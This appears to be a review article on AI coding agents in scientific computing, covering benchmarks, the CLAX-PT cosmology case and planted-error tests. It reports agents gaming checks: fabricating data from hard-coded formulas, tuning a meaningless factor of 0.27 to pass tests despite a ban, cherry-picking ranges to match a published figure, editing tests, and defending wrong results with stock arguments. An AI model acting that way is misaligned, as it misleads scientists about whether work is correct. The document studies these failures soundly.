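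They divided the scientific failures into four types, which one of the tasks for MNE-Python, a program that analyses brain signals, illustrates. The program subtracts the average signal across sensors from each sensor's signal. If there are several types of sensor, it should average each type separately.

- *Missing knowledge* (24 of Claude Opus 5's failures): the repair rests on a wrong scientific idea. An agent might think that one average over all sensors is correct.
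- *Surface repair* (2): the agent removes the visible symptom without finding the cause, perhaps by adjusting the output until the public test passes.
- *Incomplete coverage* (21): the agent corrects one part of the software but not others that depend on it. MNE-Python has a second way to do the subtraction, which the agent might overlook.
- *Failure to generalize* (11): the repair works for the case the agent saw but not for others, such as a third type of sensor.

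The counts show that current agents rarely fail these tasks because their code won't run. The split of 58 against 4 doesn't establish the shift that Baresi and colleagues describe, because the counts don't show a trend from weaker to stronger models. None of the other seven agents had any failures classed as runtime or evaluation errors, including the weakest, Qwen3.5-397B, which had 102 failures. The agents could run their code, so they had probably fixed most execution errors before submitting. Xu and colleagues had also screened out very simple fixes and tasks with unstable software environments.

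The four types also describe why a repair failed, not how the failure appeared. A repair based on a wrong idea may crash on a hidden test, so the 58 failures were not necessarily silent. Incomplete coverage is often an ordinary software engineering problem. Each failure has only one label, although a repair can have several faults.

If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, supplying it should help. Xu and colleagues added material such as scientific principles and expert guidance to 91 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 16.5% to 23.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 36.3% to 31.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the material and twelve only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In some cases, the model seems to have relied too readily on the supplied explanation.

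Faulty tests can also inflate failure counts. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked a well-known scientific programming benchmark and found 192 defects that could cause correct programs to fail. Some reference answers were wrong, some tolerances were too tight, and many problems did not state a convention that the tests required, such as a sign. After the corrections, 12 models solved 84–98% of the smaller steps, up from 45–60%.

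The models achieved those scores with background notes written by experts. Without the notes, they made more conceptual errors. On a problem about nanoparticles held in place by light, three models each wrote a different Hamiltonian. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies.

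## Reproducing published physics: separate checks for code and for physics

A published paper gives much of the detail that a short request leaves out, but an agent still has to turn it into working code. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs to reproduce figures from papers on large groups of interacting quantum particles. With a plain repair loop, generally fewer than half of the scripts ran within eight iterations, and some of those that ran simulated the wrong system. Separate checks on the code and the physics reduced both problems, although the evidence on the physics comes from only five tasks.

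### Scripts that didn't run and scripts that ran wrongly

The benchmark, QMP-Bench, has 100 tasks from 21 papers. For each task, the LLM receives the text of a paper, the figure to reproduce and the scientific software to use, such as Qiskit for quantum circuits or ITensors for chains of particles. Execution errors were still a serious obstacle for the four models, all from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4). They did better when the loop also included a search of the software's manuals.

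Longer scripts are more likely to fail. If each of a script's N functions works with probability p, independently of the others, the whole script works with probability p^N. A script with ten functions that each work 90% of the time works about 35% of the time. The plain loop also finds faults slowly, because a run usually stops at the first one. A script with nine such faults can use up all eight iterations even if every repair succeeds.

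One of the papers is about the two-chain Hubbard model, in which electrons hop along and between two parallel chains of sites and interact when they share a site. One script ran with the wrong number of electrons, and another ran with the wrong hopping terms. A solver can find the lowest energy of either system, so neither mistake produces an error message.

### Testing the code in blocks

Deng and colleagues built PhysVEC, a system that checks the code first and then the physics. An "author" agent reads the paper and writes the script, with separate functions for setting up the sites, building the Hamiltonian, choosing a starting state, running the solver and measuring the result.

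A second agent, the programming verifier, then runs two kinds of test. In a *unit test*, it runs one function from the script with working functions from a library that another agent prepared from the software's documentation. If the test crashes, the fault is probably in the script's function. The verifier tests every function in the script this way, so it can find several faults in one round.

In an *integration test*, the verifier runs the script's own functions in order, adding one at a time. In one script, the function for the sites and the function for the starting state each passed its unit test, but they failed together because the starting-state function used state names that the sites didn't have. The verifier collects the faults from the unit and integration tests, looks each one up in the documentation and repairs the script, for up to eight rounds.

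A function that builds a Hamiltonian with the wrong hopping terms can still pass every unit and integration test.

### Testing the physics

Once the script runs, a third agent, the scientific verifier, checks it against a *rubric*, a list of requirements that people wrote for that task. One rubric requires the hopping strength to be 1, the hopping terms to connect all neighbouring sites, and the plot to show a rescaled density. The agent runs this check several times, with more randomness each time, to reduce the chance of a wrong judgement.

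The agent then runs the script on *physical assertions*, which are simple cases with a known answer. The answer may be known because the system is small enough to solve exactly, a symmetry restricts the result, or a formula gives it. People also write these assertions. Finally, the agent makes the calculation more precise until the result stops changing.

One set of assertions is for a paper on electrons in a trap. In the full simulation, 20 electrons of each spin move along 200 sites. One assertion tests a smaller case with two sites (L = 2), one electron of each spin, hopping strength t = 1, interaction strength U = 0 and trap depth A = 0. It requires the lowest energy to be within 5% of −2.

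The value is easy to derive. An electron that hops between two sites has the energy matrix

```
[  0   −1 ]
[ −1    0 ]
```

whose eigenvalues are −1 and +1. The two electrons have opposite spins, so both can occupy the lower state, and without an interaction their energies simply add up to −2.

To test the script, the agent replaces the part that sets the parameters and keeps the functions that do the calculation. An error in those functions may change the answer, but this one assertion can't find an error in the interaction or the trap because it switches both off. A second assertion could set U to −4, the value in the full simulation. For two sites, the exact energy is

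E = (U − √(U² + 16t²))/2,

which gives −4.83. The table shows what some faulty scripts would return in each case.

| Script | U = 0 | U = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2 | −4.83 |
| Counts each hop twice | −4 | −6.47 |
| Has the wrong sign for U | −2 | −0.83 |
| Has the wrong trap depth | −2 | −4.83 |
| Has the wrong number of electrons in the full simulation | −2 | −4.83 |

The last two faults pass both assertions. An assertion that includes a trap could expose a wrong trap formula, but no assertion could expose a wrong number of electrons in the full simulation, because each assertion sets its own electron number. The rubric is for finding that error by comparing the script with the paper.

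### What the two kinds of check achieved

The programming tests worked: after the repairs, all the scripts ran for most combinations of model and simulation method. PhysVEC used far more tokens than the plain loop, but the programming stage cost only a few dollars per task on average.

Deng and colleagues measured physical validity on five tasks because the simulations took so much computing. PhysVEC completed more of them than the plain loop, with or without the manuals, and Qwen3-Max completed the most. Five tasks are too few to estimate how large the improvement would be across the benchmark.

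The trapped electrons were one of the five. The plain loop produced a script with the wrong trap depth, which squeezed all the electrons into a small region. With the manuals, the loop produced a density that oscillated strongly and was off centre, because the calculation hadn't converged. PhysVEC's first script also had the wrong trap depth and didn't rescale the density. The rubric exposed both errors, the corrected script passed all six assertions, and the final figure was almost identical to the published one.

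In that case the rubric found the errors and the assertions confirmed the repair. But the rubric also gave PhysVEC information that the plain loop didn't have. A fairer comparison would include the same list of requirements in the plain loop's prompt. In the MOOSE experiments, too, a report on the physics helped most when it came from an expert's specification.

Deng and colleagues say that rubrics and assertions take much less work than a full reference solution. This is plausible, since a physicist can work out the two-site energy in a few minutes. But someone still has to know which details matter, and a model may not fix an error even when it is identified. The models sometimes failed to correct subtle mistakes in a Hamiltonian even after several rounds.

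### Better documentation and a clearer request

Agents can do much better on similar problems when they are given detailed documentation for the software. In *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) put about 43,000 tokens of selected tutorials, examples and source code for one simulation package into the prompt. They also divided the work among several agents, one of which checked the results. They ran each model five times on each of three quantum problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 got a perfect score in 13 of its 15 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 8. Gemini got no perfect scores when it worked as a single agent without the documentation.

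The user had also helped complete the specification by answering questions about physical parameters, numerical settings and limits on computing time before the simulation started. An agent working from a paper has to find these details or guess them, so the success rates of the two projects aren't directly comparable.

Some of the remaining errors were silent. In a model of the molecule that detects light in the eye, the kinetic energy depends on the operator p², which is minus a second derivative. Some scripts left out the minus sign, and others used energies in electronvolts where the software required atomic units. Most failures were easy to detect, but a minority gave plausible results that only an expert would have recognised as wrong.

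During development, the checking agent repeatedly rejected correct results for a grid of spins in a magnetic field because it applied a wrong rule, that the lowest energy rises with the field strength h. The energy falls as h increases, as the formula for two spins, E = −√(J² + 4h²), shows. The false alarms stopped when the researchers enabled the model's reasoning. A written assertion would have been more reliable because it contains the right answer and doesn't depend on the model's recall.

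### Lattice QCD: the errors that only expert code revealed

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD) calculates how quarks and the strong nuclear force behave on a grid of points in space and time. The code has to multiply large arrays with many indices, and a single wrong index or sign can change the quantity it calculates without causing a crash. The agent in *LQCDMaster* therefore names the particles and the kind of measurement, and leaves a conventional program to generate the formula.

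The researchers tested the agent, which used GPT-5.4, on 70 tasks and compared each result with that of an expert's program. All 70 scripts ran. 63 results matched the expert's to within about 10⁻¹², three differed only by an overall sign, and four were wrong in other ways.

Earlier checks had removed the routine faults. Static checks, which inspect the code without running it, found two inconsistent indices and one array shape error. An LLM review found two problems with output formats or variable names, and a test run exposed one runtime error. Only the comparison with expert code revealed the sign differences and the four wrong results.

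Whether a wrong sign matters depends on what the scientist does with the result. A *two-point function* C(t) measures how strongly a particle created at one time shows up a time t later. At large t it falls roughly as e^(−mt), where m is the particle's mass, so the mass is

m = ln[C(t)/C(t + 1)].

Reversing the sign of every C leaves the ratio and the mass unchanged. A *three-point function* describes how a particle responds to an outside influence, and physicists usually divide it by a two-point function to get the strength of the response. If only the three-point function has the wrong sign, the calculated strength does too. All four of the more serious failures were in three-point functions of baryons, particles made of three quarks.

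The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched the expert results on 56 tasks. Some of its mismatches were only differences in output layout, but in other tasks it assigned the wrong types of quark. But on the 15 baryon three-point tasks, it missed the expert result only twice, compared with five times for GPT-5.4. Comparing the two models' results would therefore have revealed at least three of GPT-5.4's five mismatches, even without expert code.

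The domain tools also mattered for getting code to run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had the software's documentation but not the expert instructions or the formula generator. It didn't produce a runnable script for any of the 20 simplest tasks.

### Papers reproduced from scratch

In *PRBench*, agents had to write their own code for the algorithms behind 30 physics papers and reproduce the published data. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Its overall score, which gave the most weight to the data, was 34%. No agent scored above 90% on all the measures for any paper.

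Many agents described the right equations but then made a mistake in the code. One had to reconstruct a short laser pulse with a Fourier transform but left out a step that puts the frequencies in the right order. This shifted the pulse from time zero to 500 femtoseconds earlier, outside the range of the plot, so almost all the plotted intensities were zero. The agent could have found the mistake by working back from the missing pulse, but agents almost never worked back from a wrong result to its cause, and they rarely tested parts of the code on cases with a known answer.

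Other mistakes were harder to see. In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced a set of coupled equations with a simpler equation for a particle in a fixed potential. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6–14 MeV, when the benchmark allowed at most 0.5 MeV. Someone comparing only the total energies would have missed the error.

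Some agents responded to crashes or slow simulations by making up the data. In one task, the agent wrote most of a simulation of a quantum chain but then drew the figures from decay formulas with hard-coded constants. The instructions prohibited this. The output files had the right format, so a repair loop that only checks for a crash or a missing file would have accepted them.

### When the workflow is still the problem

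In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more problems at an earlier stage. Their benchmark, AUTOMAT, has 85 claims from ten papers, such as a value for the energy of a defect in a crystal. Agents had to work out the procedure, run it and decide whether the result supported the claim. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding on 53% of the claims, while Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 23%.

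Agents did worst when they had to reconstruct the procedure mainly from the paper. Apart from Claude Opus 4.6, they almost never succeeded on those claims. When agents also received the essential code, trained models or data, success rates rose to 37–71%. The most common problem was an incomplete procedure, which affected 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. Failures to set up or finish a calculation affected 14% of its runs, compared with 40% of runs by a purpose-built agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

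Understanding the claim was much easier. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same papers and files but didn't let it run anything. An LLM grader gave it an average of 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims and 3.83 for identifying the right parameters. On 28 claims, it understood the goal well but got the method and parameters largely wrong.

These failures were often visible, but the agents still didn't recover. One agent needed data files for three chemical elements. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent assumed that the caesium and lead files were too. When the server couldn't find those versions, the agent concluded that the data weren't available, although both files existed as version 1. In another run, the agent correctly noticed that the input files described the wrong kind of defect, but it gave up after less than nine minutes of the 72 hours allowed.

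The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. *PRBench* includes only papers that describe their methods in detail and calculations that finish within a few hours. AUTOMAT draws on materials science, where papers often omit standard settings, and its agents had to run specialist programs, sometimes without the right input files. An agent can't produce a silent failure if it never finishes the calculation.

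Newer models seem to have less trouble with execution. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 56 projects based on physicists' own research, without giving them the resulting papers. Each model tried every project three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 runs. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's runs concluded that its main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than execution errors or gaps in knowledge.

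Success rates on such benchmarks can also include runs that match the published result through a faulty analysis. One AUTOMAT claim was that a model for predicting alloy phases was about 89% accurate at temperatures between 1250 and 1450. The temperature was in the last of the data's 35 columns, but the agent used column 18. It then tried several ranges of values and kept the one that gave the accuracy closest to the published figure. The result was 88.94%, and the run counted as a success, although the agent had tested the model on the wrong set of alloys.

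## Galaxy clustering code that matched its reference for the wrong reason

A program can match its reference in every test and still contain the wrong physics. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, the cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen describes a case from the development of CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Claude Code wrote it under his supervision in April 2026, in 57 sessions over 12 working days. Near the end, the agent multiplied one term by 0.27, and all the tests passed. The number had no meaning in the theory, and a correct formula replaced it 50 minutes later.

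### What the program calculates

Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Cosmologists describe how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale with a power spectrum, P(k), where a larger wavenumber k means a smaller scale. The preferred distance appears as small wiggles in P(k).

Large flows of matter have since moved the galaxies around and smeared out the wiggles. If the smearing is the same in every direction, it shrinks them by a factor of e^(−Σ²k²), where Σ measures how far the matter has moved. But astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on how fast the galaxy is moving towards or away from us. Motion along the line of sight therefore shifts a galaxy's apparent position as well as its real one, and the smearing is stronger in that direction:

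Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO².

Here μ is 0 for waves across the line of sight and 1 for waves along it, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two σ's measure the flows. The second term vanishes at μ = 0 and μ = 1, so Σ² is σ_v² across the line of sight and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it. With f = 0.7, Σ² is 2.89 times as large along the line of sight as across it. At a scale where smearing reduces the wiggles to 61% of their height across the line of sight, it reduces them to 24% along it.

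CLAX-PT calculates nine power spectra. Three leave out the effect of redshift, while the other six include it and describe how the clustering of matter and of galaxies varies with direction. The reference was CLASS-PT, an established C program that *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (the CLASS-PT paper) introduced in 2020. Nguyen wanted a version that matched CLASS-PT to about 1% and could also calculate how its predictions change with each input.

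### Fifteen issues

Nguyen set rules for the project before the agent wrote any code. Tests came first, so the agent always had the correct output to aim for. A shared log recorded what earlier sessions had tried. The rules also required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters and banned "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

Nguyen documented 15 issues and reports that the agent resolved ten of them alone. The agent compared the code's intermediate results with CLASS-PT's until it found where they diverged, then corrected that step. For example, one grid had the wrong spacing, and one matrix was stored in the wrong order. Most of these faults produced wrong numbers without crashing the code.

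Two more issues took less time because Nguyen noticed that a result was the wrong size. One was a stray factor of h³, where h is the Hubble constant in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec. If h is 0.67, this factor makes the result about 70% too small, but comparing the shapes of the curves can't reveal it.

The last three needed his judgment. He proposed a new design, rejected the tuned factor and identified the formula that should replace it.

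The counts are approximate. The events that the appendix lists as handled by the agent alone include the introduction of the tuned factor and a correction to a test. Excluding those two leaves nine faults in the code that the agent fixed by itself. The development log also doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit relies on Nguyen's memory and the agent's review of the log.

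### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

The three spectra without the redshift effect soon passed their tests, but the other six were off by 8–86%. The agent spent 33 sessions on them, adjusting coefficients, adding terms and comparing its matrices with CLASS-PT's entry by entry. Each change improved one spectrum and made another worse.

The agent's design assumed the smearing was the same in every direction. This let the program average over directions using precomputed coefficients and apply the smearing separately.

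A simplified case with only two directions, across and along the line of sight, shows why no choice of coefficients could work. Redshift also makes clustering look stronger along the line of sight, by a factor of (1 + f)², which is again 2.89 for f = 0.7. Writing x for σ_v²k², the average height of the wiggles is

½(e^(−x) + 2.89e^(−2.89x)).

A design with uniform smearing can only produce c·e^(−x), where c is a fixed coefficient. To match the correct average, c would have to equal ½(1 + 2.89e^(−1.89x)), which is 1.70 at x = 0.1 but 1.06 at x = 0.5, so no fixed coefficient works at every scale.

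Nguyen first tried a general prompt. He suggested that the design itself might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider whether the design could represent the physics at all. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

He then told the agent that the smearing depends on direction, and proposed calculating the full spectrum at a set of angles and combining the results numerically. The agent built this in one session. The errors fell to about 1–2%, and four of the six spectra had errors below 1%.

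The agent already had access to the information it needed. In its first sessions, it mapped CLASS-PT's source code without being asked and found two versions of the calculation, one with uniform smearing and one with direction-dependent smearing. It chose the simpler version because the tests didn't need a geometric correction that came with the other. When the tests kept failing, it never reconsidered that choice.

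Nguyen's hint included both a fact about the physics and a plan for the code, so it isn't clear which part made the difference. He also didn't test whether pointing the agent to the other version, without explaining the physics, would have been enough.

The shared log didn't help here because it only stopped the agent from repeating failed attempts, and each of these attempts was new. Nguyen now suggests a human review after about 5–10 sessions without steady improvement, which he estimates would have flagged the problem around session 30.

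### The factor of 0.27

After the redesign, two spectra were still off by 1–2% near the wiggles. The agent traced the error to the leading term of the calculation,

P_tree(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²)P_w(k),

where P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum and P_w is the wiggles. It introduced a number, α, to scale the correction in brackets and searched between 0 and 1 for the value that made the largest error as small as possible. At α = 0.27, all nine spectra passed. Some agents in the finite element study changed their tests to match a faulty program, whereas this one changed the program to match the tests.

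The agent's instructions banned fudge factors, but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. That reading had some basis, because the theory does have free parameters that cosmologists fit to data. However, each of those represents a physical effect, such as small-scale processes that the calculation leaves out, while α corresponds to nothing in the theory.

Nguyen asked what α meant in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent replied that α came from neither the derivation nor CLASS-PT. Setting α to zero pushed some errors above 1% even in the spectra without the redshift effect, a sign that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere.

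The fault was the same physics mistake as before. The redesign had put direction-dependent smearing into the higher-order terms, but the leading term still used uniform smearing, even though the agent had been told a day earlier that smearing depends on direction. With Nguyen's guidance, the agent moved the leading term into the same sum over angles, which took three lines of code. All nine spectra then passed without a tuned number.

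### Why agreement at one setting is weak evidence

Let M(θ) be the correct prediction for cosmological parameters θ, and let W(θ, α) be a wrong model with an adjustable number α. If the agent chooses α to make W equal M at one setting, θ₀, the two will agree there whether or not W is right anywhere else. The agreement only shows that a suitable α exists. Testing the model requires a setting that was not used to choose α.

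The case with two directions makes this concrete. Suppose the agent fits the coefficient c at f = 0.7 and x = 0.5, then uses it for universes where structure grows at a different rate. Keeping x fixed gives these heights for the wiggles:

| Growth rate f | Correct height | Fitted model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.644 | −4% |
| 0.7 (used for the fit) | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.644 | +7% |

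No test at f = 0.7, however precise, can distinguish the fitted model from the correct one. A fit can hide a missing term this way, and it can also hide an error that researchers planted.

The tests that α = 0.27 passed covered nine spectra at hundreds of scales, but they provided less independent evidence than those numbers imply because they all used the same cosmology and redshift. They also only required α to bring errors of 1–2% below 1%. A much stricter tolerance would have failed even the corrected program, which still differed from CLASS-PT by up to 0.89% on the same kind of spectrum.

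Nguyen reports that tests at other cosmologies were part of the project from the start, but that his question and the test with α = 0 exposed the problem. He doesn't report how the version with α = 0.27 performed at other cosmologies, so his claim that it would have been wrong there is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the smearing depends on f, which varies with the cosmology.

A related project had a similar gap in its tests. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The goal was to match a reference to within 0.1% across the full parameter range, but for a while the agent tested only one set of parameters. The program eventually came within 1% of the reference on its main outputs, but it still wasn't accurate enough in some regimes.

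### Passing more tests

Testing at more settings makes a lucky fit less likely but doesn't rule it out. The developer of CAMB, another widely used cosmology program, revised it with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. *CAMB v2* (2026) describes accuracy tests covering more than a hundred sets of inputs. When a test failed, one agent located the responsible lines, another wrote a patch, and a third checked whether the patch made physical sense.

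The agents were good at finding a small change that made a test pass but much less reliable at finding the right one. Some patches met the required accuracy by numerical coincidence, and the physicist had to reject them and send the agents back to search. *CAMB v2* doesn't report how many such patches there were or how many of the input sets each one passed.

The suspect term also has to matter in the settings tested. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes a program that coding agents wrote, under human direction, to simulate gas and magnetic fields in space. In one session, an agent added a published method that corrects errors in slow flows. The code lacked a pressure term, so the correction cancelled out. It still passed the standard shock tests, because shocks involve fast flows and are a weak check on this correction. Finding the mistake took a line-by-line comparison with the published equations.

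### How much one case can show

Nguyen concludes that the rules and supervision, more than the model's ability, determined whether the code could be trusted. His project can't establish this, because he didn't repeat it with a different model or a different set of rules. A stronger model might have flagged the design as a problem by itself, and a less attentive physicist might have accepted α.

The record is probably also biased in the human's favour. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so there were few chances to see his intuition mislead it. He acknowledges this and reports no case where his intuition did so. The session transcripts had been deleted by the time he reviewed the project, so some details cannot be checked.

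The later projects suggest the problem isn't unique to this one. The developers accepted the agent's work without correction in 20 of the 60 sessions that produced *Aether.jl*. Of the other 40, 12 mainly needed help with the physics or the numerical methods. These figures come from the developers' own records and don't show how many of the mistakes had passed tests.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

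In CLAX-PT, a wrong formula gave acceptable numbers. An agent can also calculate something correctly but misunderstand why it works. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Position* using Geant4, a standard toolkit for simulating particles. In 28 runs, coding agents analysed simulated light from particles passing a detector in ice to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

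The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is one way to tell muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the part of its track that points light at the detector produces a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds. At 10 metres, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

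Eulig looked for runs in which the result held up on the agent's own data, but the explanation contradicted that data or claimed more than the data supported. Eulig found 4 among the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 among the 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract for *Position* gives the Gemini figure as 4 of 8. The full text counts another Gemini run as an ordinary failure, because the agent claimed an almost complete separation when its data showed little better than chance.

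Three of the four Claude cases came from the five runs without hints. All three agents measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst of early light. The one-nanosecond measure shows the opposite for the same events.

The agents' measure depended mainly on how many photons each event had. Electron events had about eight times as many as muon events, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Suppose a muon event lasts 40 nanoseconds and an electron event lasts 200 because of a single late photon. The first quarter is then 10 nanoseconds for the muon but 50 for the electron, long enough to include nearly all of its light. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

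The agents reported that their method became weaker with distance, but they were wrong about why it worked. Reading the code wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because the code correctly calculated the quantity they had chosen.

All five Claude agents that were given the one-nanosecond measure in the prompt used it correctly. Another five received a false claim that electrons have the larger early share, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. One of these five still chose the overall spread of arrival times as its measure. It explained that a muon's track spreads the light over 10–15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, against 6.52 for electrons.

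Eulig suggests testing an agent's explanation by using it to make a prediction for a setting the agent didn't use to support it. For instance, if a muon's long track causes the wider spread, the spread should be clearly wider at 10 metres too. This check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three required comparing the agent's measure with one already known to work, which isn't possible in most new research. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. The prediction check can also miss a wrong explanation that happens to make a correct prediction.

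The counts are too small to show how common the problem is, and Eulig classified all the runs alone. When the prompt required the agents to challenge their own conclusions, none of the five Claude runs had the problem, but both Gemini runs did.

### When further questions make the argument better

In the MOOSE simulation of graphene growth, GPT and Claude also defended incorrect results. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He use the term *false summit* for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics.

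Claude's most persistent defence was that the results were expected because the reaction was slow compared with the movement of the gas. It used this argument for three successive versions of the model, each with different faults. The first had no term to slow growth as the surface filled up. The second used a fixed methane concentration instead of the local one. In the third, 98.5% of the surface was covered in half a second, partly because the density formula was upside down.

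When the researcher questioned the last result, Claude repeated the argument. After a second prompt it gave a more detailed version, and after a third it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. GPT had used much the same argument for its own models, where errors had made the reaction almost disappear. Because the argument was used to explain both a reaction 200 times too fast and one that barely happened, it is not evidence that either result is right.

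An independent estimate was more useful. Dividing the number of surface sites by the rate at which carbon arrives gives a rough time for the surface to fill. With published reaction rates, that time was on the order of 100 seconds, far longer than half a second. The researchers then checked the equations by hand and found the faults.

The agent in Nguyen's project gave a straight answer when he asked where α came from, possibly because it could check this against the derivation and CLASS-PT's source code. A question about whether a result makes sense is easier to answer with a plausible story. This compares only two projects, but asking where each number came from at least produces an answer that a scientist can verify.

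Chiang and He use *silent drift* to mean a wrong value passing unnoticed from one stage of a project to the next. GPT set the speed of the gas entering the reactor to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The researcher didn't find the error until 13 prompts later, after GPT had built further stages of the model on that value.

The check at that stage could not have caught it. For smooth flow between flat walls or through a tube, theory fixes the ratio of centre speed to average speed, and the researchers' test required the centre speed to be twice the inlet speed. An inlet speed of 14.6 with a centre speed of 29.2 passes, and so does 3.45 with 6.9.

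The correct speed follows from the reactor's settings. Gas enters at 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the reactor's pressure of 0.8 torr, compared with 760 in the atmosphere, and an inlet temperature of 300 K, it expands to

100.5 × (760/0.8) × (300/273) ≈ 105,000 cm³ per minute,

or about 1,750 cm³ per second. The tube is 2.54 cm wide and has a cross-section of 5.07 cm², so the gas enters at 1,750/5.07 ≈ 345 cm per second, or 3.45 metres per second.

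## Planted errors: whether agents find faults that raise no exception

The errors in the galaxy and graphene simulations are known only because a researcher found them. Others may remain, so these cases can't be used to measure what share of silent errors agents catch. A more direct test is to plant an error that leaves the program running and count how often an agent reports it. Researchers tested a checker this way with edited MOOSE files, and the same method can test the agents themselves.

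Some planted errors are too easy to find. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that an agent can find a randomly flipped sign with simple algebra, without understanding the physics. A better test is an equation that is consistent with the rest of the work but wrong for the system being studied. Abram also notes that finding an error is easier than reviewing work for correctness, because an agent that knows an error exists doesn't have to judge whether anything is wrong. The test should also include some error-free work, since otherwise an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

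### Four errors in a modelling guide

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the instructions for simulating a porous silver electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The instructions were a long guide to the equations, parameters and numerical methods. An agent followed them to write the program in five stages, and a person looked at the plots after each stage before letting the agent continue.

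The researchers put one error in each of four copies of the guide and left a fifth copy unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 built one simulation from each copy. They told it to follow the guide exactly and log any discrepancy, without mentioning the planted errors. They counted an error as detected only if, in its log, the agent called it a defect, named the affected relation and proposed a correction.

| Change to the guide | Effect on the simulation | Did the agent find it? | Clue |
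|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed a sign in a boundary condition | The solver failed | Yes | The guide had the opposite sign elsewhere |
| Left a term out of a conservation law | The equations no longer determined every unknown | Only after a hint | The researcher's hint |
| Left out the correction for diffusion in porous material | It ran normally | No | None |
| Gave the wrong units for a gas diffusion formula | Diffusion coefficients were 30 times too high | Yes | The values were too large, and the units didn't fit the formula's constant |

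Castro and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on whether the guide contradicted itself than on how serious or visible the error was. They had edited passages that would reveal an error, but contradictions remained in the two cases that the agent solved alone. The missing conservation term had the most visible effect, yet the agent needed help to find it.

However, a contradiction doesn't always lead agents to find a fault. An early version of the guide accidentally contained two formulas for diffusion in the electrode, one with the porous correction and one without. Their results differed by a factor of 3.54, but none of the agents mentioned the conflict. Nothing had visibly gone wrong in those builds, so the agents had less reason to search the guide.

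Another possible explanation is that omissions are harder to find than wrong statements. Both errors that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't find on its own were omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and saw a similar pattern. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

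With only one build per error, chance may also have affected the results. The reversed sign had occurred naturally in five of six early builds because the guide didn't state its sign convention. The solver failed in all five, but the agent found the cause in only some of them.

Agents were very useful for more ordinary mistakes. While the researchers were developing the guide, the agents caught without human help all the syntax errors and most of the convergence failures caused by the code. They also caught sign, unit and mathematical errors that are tedious to find by hand.

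### The missing correction for porous material

Dissolved molecules can move through a porous electrode only along its winding, liquid-filled pores. A simulation usually treats the electrode as a uniform material with a lower, *effective* diffusivity. The common Bruggeman correction sets this to D_eff = ε^1.5 D, where D is the diffusivity in free liquid and ε is the fraction of the electrode's volume filled with liquid. If ε is 0.45, D_eff is about 0.3D.

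Castro and colleagues removed the correction from every equation, example and derived number in the guide. The resulting simulation converged at every stage and conserved charge to within 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The charge check couldn't expose the error, because charge is conserved whatever the diffusivity is.

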